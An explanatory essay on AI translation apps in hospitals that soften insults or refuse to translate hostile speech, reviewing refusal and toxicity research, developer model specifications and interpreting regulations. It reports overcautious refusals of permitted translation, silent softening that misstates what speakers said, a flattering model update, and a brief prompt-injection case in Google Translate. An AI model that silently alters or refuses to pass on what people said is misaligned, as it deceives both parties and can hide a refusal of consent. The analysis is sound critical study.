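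Refusals extend to tasks that don't require the model to endorse anything. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) asked a model to paraphrase sentences containing slurs, without telling it to tone them down. The model occasionally refused when a sentence was extremely offensive.

Models sometimes refuse even when the user asks them to make text less hostile. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would rewrite hateful posts to remove the hate. GPT-4o mini wrongly refused 11.78% of the posts in one English collection. When the researchers used a translation model to put the posts into Chinese first, the figure fell to 1.09%. The posts meant much the same in both languages, so the refusals must have depended partly on the English wording. The translation model evidently translated posts that GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite.

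The Tilburg talk suggests that softening and refusal may result from the same pressure. Early versions of Gemini neutralised the hate speech, and later ones refused to translate it. In the father's case, refusal would be less dangerous than softening if the doctor could tell that it came from the app. A higher accuracy score might not reflect this difference.

### What the deployer asks for

A business that builds a translation app on someone else's model usually writes standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which the app's users don't see. *CREST* (2025), another project that needed safety data in many languages, told its models to translate faithfully "regardless of the formality or sensitivity of the content". A hospital could write the same, or it could ask for professional and respectful translations. A model could reasonably take the second instruction as a reason to remove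 "idiot", though whoever wrote it may have been thinking of the hospital's own staff. The instruction quoted earlier in connection with cultural brokers, to adjust for cultural sensitivities where appropriate, could be read the same way.

Instructions have a limited effect. Havaldar and colleagues measured how closely the politeness of a translation followed that of the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For translations into Japanese, the score was 0.39 with a plain request, 0.55 when they asked the model to preserve the style, and 0.70 when they also supplied examples of how native speakers express the same degree of politeness. In the Indonesian film study, however, repeated prompting did little to change how ChatGPT handled taboo words.

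A hospital should therefore test how its instructions affect the app's translations. It could run a few dozen angry sentences through the app in each language its patients speak and ask a bilingual staff member to check the translations, which would take an afternoon per language.

### Separating safety training from the rest

People often blame safety training when an AI translator softens an insult. Ge and colleagues, for example, say that safety filters sanitise offensive expressions, but their experiment didn't compare models with and without such training. Several of the other causes would produce the same polite Tamil.

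A researcher can test whether later training causes the softening by comparing a base model with its trained version. A base model doesn't follow instructions well, but it can continue a pattern, so the researcher can show it several sentences with their translations and then the father's sentence. If the base model keeps "idiot" and the trained version turns it into "unreasonable", the later training is probably responsible. The safety examples in that training still might not be the cause, because the same training also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in an assistant's voice. A stricter test would give two copies of one base model the same further training, but leave out the safety examples for one of them. Few people outside the developers could run this test, since companies rarely publish those examples.

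| Suspected cause | What to compare | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Milder wording in the training data | Insults and equally strong compliments, in a base model | Both come out flatter |
| Safety training | Two copies of a model, only one of them with safety examples | Only that copy softens insults, and it leaves compliments alone |
| The deployer's instructions | One model with and without the system prompt | The insult returns when the prompt goes |
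| A separate filter | The model's own output and what the user receives | The insult is in the first but not the second |

*Translate, then Detect* includes something close to one of these tests. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which sometimes refused to translate toxic comments, and trained it further on a large set of translations. Refusals fell in all 17 languages, and the retrained model translated every comment in the sample that people checked. A developer can therefore remove many refusals without building a new model. But the researchers added translation training rather than removing safety training, and the people who checked the sample were looking for refusals, not softened insults.

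Google's products offer another suggestive comparison. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that Google switched Translate to Gemini models in late 2025. The Tilburg study found no softening in Google Translate in 2025 or 2026, while Gemini itself refused. If Gemini was already handling the Italian subtitles in Translate, then related models behaved in opposite ways, and the difference must come from how Google trained, instructed or filtered each product.

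Google Translate and the older specialist systems are also evidence against safety training being the only cause. Havaldar and colleagues tested NLLB, which Meta built only for translation. It was among the worst at preserving style, though it was also one of the smaller models.

### When translation adds an insult

Machine translation researchers have put far more work into the opposite error, in which a translation contains toxic words that the original doesn't. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), from the Meta project that produced NLLB, named this "added toxicity". The project compiled lists of toxic words in 200 languages and used them to filter out training examples in which the original and its translation didn't match in toxicity. In principle, this should also remove some human translations that dropped an insult.

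Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, then measured the problem by translating more than 472,000 English sentences about people of different ages, religions, abilities and other characteristics into 164 languages. Between 0% and 5% of the translations contained toxicity that was not in the English, depending on the language. This added toxicity was most common in languages with little training data, and in sentences about sexual orientation, gender and sex, or ability. People who checked a sample in eight languages confirmed the errors.

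Some of the offensive words missing from the original came from mistranslation. Others appeared when the model relied little on the original and more or less made up the translation, which researchers call hallucination. In a clinic, a mother might mention her son's disability in ordinary terms and the doctor might hear a slur. The doctor would blame her for a word she never said, and she would not know why the doctor had become cold.

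Developers have since reduced the problem. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, built MinTox, a filter that works during translation of both speech and text. It removed roughly 25% to 95% of added toxicity, depending on the material. *Seamless* (2023), which describes Meta's speech translation system, also covers detecting and reducing added toxicity. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that, across 207 languages, fewer than 1.5% of translations by any of four systems showed added toxicity.

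Filters of this kind can soften a translation if they go wrong. A filter can distinguish an insult that the model invented from one that the father shouted only if it checks the original as well as the translation and detects the insult in both. If it detects the English word but misses the Turkish one, it will treat a correct translation as added toxicity and remove it.

The test in *Omnilingual MT* is one-sided too. It compares a toxicity score for each translation with the score for the original and flags the translation if toxicity has increased. The paper concludes that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the original, but the test would not flag a system that replaced every insult with a compliment.

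### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI says the document gives users and developers control within defined boundaries and includes a chain of command for resolving conflicts. Techyes, reporting on one version, summarised the rule on sensitive material as "transform sensitive content but don't create it", and gave translating a sentence about drugs as an example of what a model should be able to do.

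The same principle seems to cover an insult that a user supplies, since the father wrote it and the model only has to transform it. The principle allows the model to translate the insult but doesn't settle how strong the translation should be, since "You are being unreasonable" would also be a transformation of the sentence.

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often, with updates in both February and April 2025 according to *SpecEval* (2025), so a rule in one version may not be in the next. A published rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *SpecEval* reports that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged this at the time. A model that flatters its users might well also soften insults when it translates for them.

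*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its model Claude, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should act on. These are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Other people can be present without being principals. In the document's example, Claude translates for someone, and the person who wanted the translation is a principal but the other party is not.

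If the father opens the app on his own phone, he is the principal and the paediatrician is a non-principal. Claude works for him and needn't follow her instructions. It should still care about her wellbeing and, as Askell and colleagues say of the other side in a negotiation, be honest and considerate towards her without representing her interests. If he insults her, it is hard to be both, because sparing her the word might be considerate but honesty means letting her hear it.

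Under its honesty rules, Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, even with white lies to keep things pleasant. The translator example doesn't mention insults, so applying the rules to them takes interpretation. When Claude says "You are an idiot" for the father, it isn't asserting that the doctor is one, and nobody is deceived. If it presents "I'd prefer another doctor" as a translation, the doctor will have a false belief about what the father said, and the father will have one about what the doctor heard.

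Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to give someone a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't doing the whole job. Under these rules, an app built on Claude could leave out an insult only if it told the father and the doctor that it had done so.

The position is less clear if the hospital supplies the app on a tablet that the doctor and the father share. The hospital is then the operator, and the doctor and the father may both count as users. Operators can restrict what Claude does without giving a reason, so an instruction not to swear would probably be acceptable. But Askell and colleagues say that operators can't have Claude deceive users, or withhold information from them, in ways that damage their interests. Hiding a father's refusal of consent from his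 son's doctor would surely damage both his interests and hers.

A translator also has to distinguish instructions from speech it should translate. Claude should treat instructions from a non-principal as information, so if the father is the only user and the doctor says, "Leave out anything rude," Claude should translate the remark, not obey it. Models can get this wrong. The Decoder reports that people could type a question in Chinese into Google Translate, add an instruction in English, and get an answer instead of a translation. Speech makes the distinction harder. If the father mutters "don't tell her that" just after his outburst, the app has to work out whether he is talking to it or to his wife.

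## Which role a softening AI translator takes

The father's app translated "You are an idiot, and you are not touching my son again" as "I'm not happy, and I'd prefer another doctor." We could ask a human interpreter what they were trying to do, but we have to infer the app's role from the translation, its instructions and how it handles other sentences.

The app's rendition does badly on most of the six questions about altered renditions. The app dropped the insult and weakened the refusal without disclosing either change. The doctor avoids an unpleasant moment, the hospital avoids a quarrel, and the developer avoids a screenshot of its product calling a doctor an idiot, but the father gains nothing. Neither he nor the doctor authorised the changes, although someone at the hospital may have written an instruction that encouraged them.

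The app also had little information to justify a change. One prompt in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* encourages a model to translate liberally for cultural relevance, but gives the model only a description of the conversation and the two users' languages. A human interpreter in the room would at least see the doctor reaching for the boy's arm.

The original words are easier to recover from an app than from most interpreters, because the app can store the recording and both texts. A doctor who suspected the translation could have someone else check it against the original within minutes. But the translation gives her no reason to suspect it, and the father can't read the English on the screen.

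### Five readings of the same sentence

An app that softens hostile speech could be a conduit that makes errors, a cultural broker that doesn't tell the parties when it intervenes, an advocate for the listener, a gatekeeper for whoever deployed it, or a speaker protecting its maker's reputation. One softened sentence fits all five roles, so we have to look at what else the app does to tell which one it takes.

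A faulty conduit should lose friendliness as readily as hostility. Some evidence fits this. Havaldar and colleagues found that translations drifted towards the middle of the politeness scale, and other researchers found translators adding insults. A flat synthetic voice also removes warmth along with anger. Writing for Australia's professional body for translators and interpreters, Hlavac (2025) says in *AUSIT Position Statement* that machine interpreting doesn't reproduce tone or emphasis at all, though some newer systems try to. Errors can also lean consistently in one direction, so a tendency towards mildness doesn't prove that the translator is protecting anyone.

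A cultural broker would soften a remark more for some listeners than for others. To test whether an AI translator does this, a researcher could have it translate the father's sentence into English twice, once for a doctor in Glasgow and once for a doctor in Singapore. *Bridging the Usability Gap* suggests the two versions would differ little, because it argues that current machine interpreters have no model of the distance between two cultures and no awareness of the listener's background. When they translate an idiom well, it argues, they are matching a familiar pattern. A model instructed to adapt to the culture comes closer to being a broker. But the prompt that encourages liberal translation also calls for the listener to understand "the full implication of the message", and a paediatrician who hears only the softened remark doesn't understand it.

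An advocate for the listener would soften the insult most when its target was listening. If the father told a receptionist that the doctor was an idiot, the advocate would have less reason to change it. The published tests didn't compare listeners, but AI translators softened text in them even when there was nobody to protect, which counts against the advocate reading. Ge and colleagues got over-polite Tamil versions of posts that they needed for content moderation, and early versions of Gemini neutralised lines from film subtitles.

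If an AI translator softened speech as a gatekeeper, the softening would depend on the deployer's instructions and stop when they changed. Hospitals can influence tone without meaning to hide anything. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, reports that one American vendor, Jaide Health, lets hospitals tailor its glossaries, tone and terminology. A hospital that chose a courteous tone for its own staff might also make a hostile father sound courteous. Jaide also has translators sort their corrections to its drafts into style, clarity and critical errors of meaning. A translator could easily file a softened insult under style, where it would look harmless. But softening can happen without a gatekeeper, since no hospital was involved in the Tamil posts or the subtitles.

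Developers would prefer that their models not produce slurs, even when translating someone else's words. If this explains the softening, it should depend on particular words, leave compliments unchanged and be more common in general assistants than in dedicated translators. Several findings fit this explanation. Gemini refused to translate hate speech that Google Translate translated in full. In *Translate, then Detect*, further training on translations reduced refusals. GPT-4o mini even refused some requests to remove the hate from posts.

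This supports the claim that training a model not to write insults can also affect how it translates other people's insults. In Goffman's terms, the model is only the animator of the father's insult, the one who voices it, but it has been trained as if it were responsible for what the insult says. The evidence doesn't show whether the developers were thinking of their reputation or of users who don't want a chatbot to abuse them.

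| Reading | Result that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit that makes errors | Insults and compliments both come out flatter | Politeness drifts to the middle, and some translations add insults |
| Cultural broker that doesn't step out | Softening varies with the listener's culture | Little, unless the instructions ask for adaptation |
| Advocate for the listener | Softening stops when the target isn't listening | Softening also happens with no listener to protect |
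| Gatekeeper for the deployer | The insult returns when the instructions change | Instructions affect tone, but softening happens without a deployer |
| Speaker protecting its maker | Offensive words trigger softening in any situation | Refusals differ between related products and fall after translation training |

The evidence favours the view that the general drift in politeness comes from a faulty conduit, and that refusals and cleaned-up slurs come from the developer's caution. The evidence is thin, though, because most of it comes from written text and the comparison of Google's products was qualitative.

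If an app also weakens the father's refusal, that is most likely an error, whatever the reason for dropping "idiot", because it helps no one the app might be serving. A good broker would want the doctor to understand him. An advocate for the doctor would want to stop her from examining a child without consent, and so would the hospital. The developer gains nothing by hiding the father's refusal.

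### When the insult is aimed at the user

If the father is using the app on his own phone, he is its principal and the doctor is a non-principal. When the app softens his insult, it shields the doctor but misrepresents what he said.

Now suppose the doctor loses her temper and tells him, "People like you never listen, and then you blame us." The app translates this into Turkish as "It is important to follow the instructions," and he thanks her. This time the app has withheld the insult from its own user. He might have asked for another doctor, complained or brought a relative to the next appointment if he had known what she said.

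Keeping information from the user is the more obvious failure, because he is the person the app is there to help. Misstating what he says can be more dangerous, since that is how he gives or refuses consent. But the doctor's harshest sentences can matter just as much. "If you take him home now, he could die" threatens the father's face (his public self-image), but if the app softens it, he might take the boy home and the boy could die.

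Softening is easier to defend when the user asks for it. A receptionist who hears abuse all day might set the app to say "he swore at you" instead of repeating the words. The father might ask the app to make him sound polite. The polite sentence would still be his own, much as a letter is still yours if a friend helped you write it. But he can't check the English, so the app should first read it back to him in Turkish. He would then notice if his refusal had been left out.

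When the doctor and the father share a tablet, filtering what she hears also alters what he is telling her. He should know that she has switched the filter on, and she should be able to see where the app removed something.

To test which role a model takes, researchers could have it translate the same insults twice, saying first that the speaker is its user and then that the listener is. If the model softened them equally, the softening would depend on the words and not on which person was its user.

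### Refusing, or translating with a note

A developer that doesn't want its app to repeat an insult could have it refuse openly, with an announcement in both languages. Both parties then know that something is missing, and the father can rephrase. But until he does, the doctor doesn't know that he has withdrawn consent, and a man who is already shouting may react badly to a machine that corrects his language.

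A full rendition with an open note avoids this, whether a human interpreter or an app adds the note. The app could give its note in both languages and in a different voice, so that nobody mistakes it for the father's words. But notes take time, and a doctor who heard one after every sentence would stop listening to them, so the app should add them only when the translation alone would mislead.

If the developer won't let the app translate a slur, the app could mark the omission and translate everything else: "You are a [slur], and you are not touching my son again." The doctor could then ask to hear the word. The app should leave out only words that are purely abusive. "I know where you park" contains no rude words, but the doctor needs to hear it exactly.

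*In the Middle, Not on Top* (2026), a paper on AI that helps patients and clinicians communicate, also recommends making the system's mediating role explicit and letting patients control what it shares. Patients use that system outside the appointment to put their concerns into words, so they have time to check the result. The father has only a few seconds during a quarrel, so a visible mark or a different voice would help him more than a page of settings.

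### Can an app have a role at all?

Names for roles usually describe what somebody is trying to do. An advocate wants someone to come out well, and a gatekeeper decides what to let through. People disagree about whether AI models want or decide anything, so it may seem wrong to call an app an advocate or a gatekeeper.

A related objection is that an app isn't a participant in the encounter. An interpreter can be removed from a professional register, feel embarrassed, and meet the same doctor again, none of which applies to an app.

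Students raised a similar concern in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026). They discussed an AI that could advise a team, translate between its members' disciplines or challenge their ideas. They thought an outsider could be a useful challenger, but questioned whether its challenges were legitimate when it had no stake in the project. One expected that teammates who couldn't agree would dismiss its judgement as "not understanding the situation". The students doubted the AI's authority, though, and had no trouble describing its roles.

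The best reply is that role words can describe effects, whatever the intention. We already call the German mediators who skipped patients' remarks gatekeepers, though they only meant to save time. Bartłomiejczyk could count the attacks that interpreters weakened without knowing why they weakened them. In this sense, an app is a gatekeeper if it determines what reaches the doctor and its omissions suit the hospital.

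Calling a softening app an advocate describes its past translations well but is less useful for predicting what it will do. If an interpreter softens an insult to protect the doctor, we can expect her to speak up when the doctor is about to make a serious mistake, because she would need to do that to protect him too. We can't expect the same of an app just because its translations have looked protective so far, so the label could lead people to trust it too much.

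We also can't tell who is to blame from the effects alone. We can ask an interpreter to explain herself, and her professional body can discipline her. But when an app softens a refusal, the developer can blame the hospital's instructions, and the hospital can blame the model. Hlavac reports that most Australian government agencies consider the risk unacceptable when nobody is clearly accountable for an AI tool.

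The reading about the maker's reputation depends more on intentions than the others do, though on the company's intentions rather than the app's. Internal documents about the training could settle what the company intended, which translations alone could not, however many were examined.

### What the rules require

Under *§ 92.4 Definitions*, a US federal health regulation published online in the eCFR, a qualified human interpreter must be able to work "without changes, omissions, or additions" while preserving the original's "tone, sentiment, and emotional level". An interpreter who could only turn angry speech into polite speech wouldn't qualify. Apps don't qualify either, according to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Collaborating With Interpreters, Transliterators, and Translators*.

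The eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, which was still in force in July 2026, requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter to patients entitled to interpreting, though patients can decline. A qualified human translator must review a hospital's machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or accuracy is essential.

A translator can review a leaflet before anyone reads it, but Haynes points out that live interpreting leaves no time for correction. In its letter to health organisations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), the HHS Office for Civil Rights accepts that an ambulance crew may need machine translation while someone finds an interpreter. A human translator must then check the machine translation as soon as practicable. In the father's case, such a check might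 reveal his refusal only an hour after the examination.

Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, said that the rules require human involvement but don't clearly define a "critical" conversation. Hospitals therefore have to decide for themselves where AI is appropriate. This is hard to decide in advance, because a routine check-up becomes critical when a father withdraws his consent.

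The vendor Opalite tries to address this by flagging complex or sensitive conversations for human review and letting staff correct translations as they happen. But softening could defeat this kind of safeguard. If the system judged sensitivity from the English text alone, it probably wouldn't flag "I'd prefer another doctor."

American policy has also become more favourable to machine translation. In July 2025 the Justice Department encouraged federal agencies to save money by using AI and machine translation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. But this guidance and the executive order making English the official language apply only to federal agencies. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* says they don't change the duties of organisations that receive federal money, including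 most hospitals.

European guidance for courts is closer to a strict conduit model. Under CEPEJ's *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026), which a Council of Europe body adopted in June, interpreters don't advise, mediate or advocate, and courts shouldn't pressure them to "smooth out" hesitations and false starts. People should oversee any automated systems that courts use. If a court records a hearing to check the interpreting, it should record both the original speech and the interpretation, which would expose a softened answer.

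### What interpreters' bodies, hospitals and users want

Interpreters' organisations mostly want people to know when they are dealing with a machine and to be able to opt out. Guidance from the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024), which promotes the fair and ethical use of AI in interpreting, emphasises accountability, safety and transparency. In August 2025 the task force released the first part of a toolkit for organisations evaluating AI interpreters, described in Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*. Hlavac wants users to be able to decline AI without penalty, switch to a human interpreter at any time and find out how to complain. These rights would help the father only if he suspected something was wrong.

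NCIHC, the American health interpreters' council, expects an AI interpreter to do more than act as a good conduit. Its advice to hospitals, *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting* (Roat, 2024), was written by the trainer associated with the pyramid of roles. It lists questions for vendors, some of them based on human interpreters' duties. The questions include how well the product reproduces register and tone, how it clarifies a misunderstanding so that both parties know what it is doing, and how it will draw attention to likely cultural misunderstandings or speak up for a patient in immediate danger. Together they cover every level of the pyramid, from conduit to advocate.

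*Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, by the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, summarises a survey in which users of sign language interpreters gave nearly equal weight to the social side of interpreting and the quality of the technology. This suggests that an accurate translation in the wrong manner wouldn't satisfy them, though it doesn't show whether they would want a machine to repeat an insult.

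Hospital managers worry about delays in getting an interpreter. Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 123 American health care leaders about using AI to interpret routine, lower-risk conversations. One in five would use it immediately, and about three in four would consider it once the wait for an interpreter passed five minutes. Boostlingo sells AI interpreting, so it has an interest in the result.

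Interpreters are in short supply, though. Staff at Contra Costa Health in California told Haynes about emergency and maternity patients whose languages they couldn't cover even with a telephone service. In Melbourne, 45% of Monash Health's patients speak a language other than English at home. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the network is testing a real-time AI translator, initially in ten languages. Without an app, some patients would wait a long time for an interpreter or not get one at all, which is a good reason to make the app's translations more reliable.

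### Conduit only, or clarifier too?

The main argument for confining AI to the conduit role is that people can check a conduit's work. Someone who knows both languages can compare a translation with the original, but it is much harder to tell whether a cultural explanation is right about a particular father. A false generalisation about Turkish fathers could also reach far more doctors through software than through one misinformed interpreter. Haynes lists one AI interpreter, No Barrier, as operating at more than 150 sites in 12 American states.

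An app that never asks questions, though, will sometimes pass on nonsense. Haynes mentions discharge instructions in which "take with food" became "eat it as food". A human interpreter who was unsure of the phrase could have asked about it. Even CEPEJ, which keeps court interpreters to a narrow role, wants judges to authorise them to ask for clarification. An app could likewise ask the father whether he is refusing every examination or only one by this doctor, and tell the doctor that it has asked.

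The case for letting an app explain customs is weaker. The app may know nothing about the father except his language, and the doctor may treat a fluent explanation as expert knowledge. Like a human interpreter, it could more safely point out a possible misunderstanding and let the doctor and the father discuss it. *CC-Mediation* tests models on open remarks of this kind, but it doesn't test whether the remarks help.

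Both sides of this argument can reject silent softening. A sensible rule would let an app ask what a speaker meant when it is unsure, and raise a possible cultural misunderstanding as a question, but never change what someone said to fit its guess. In the father's case, the doctor should hear his refusal first, and the app can ask what he meant once she has taken her hands off his son.
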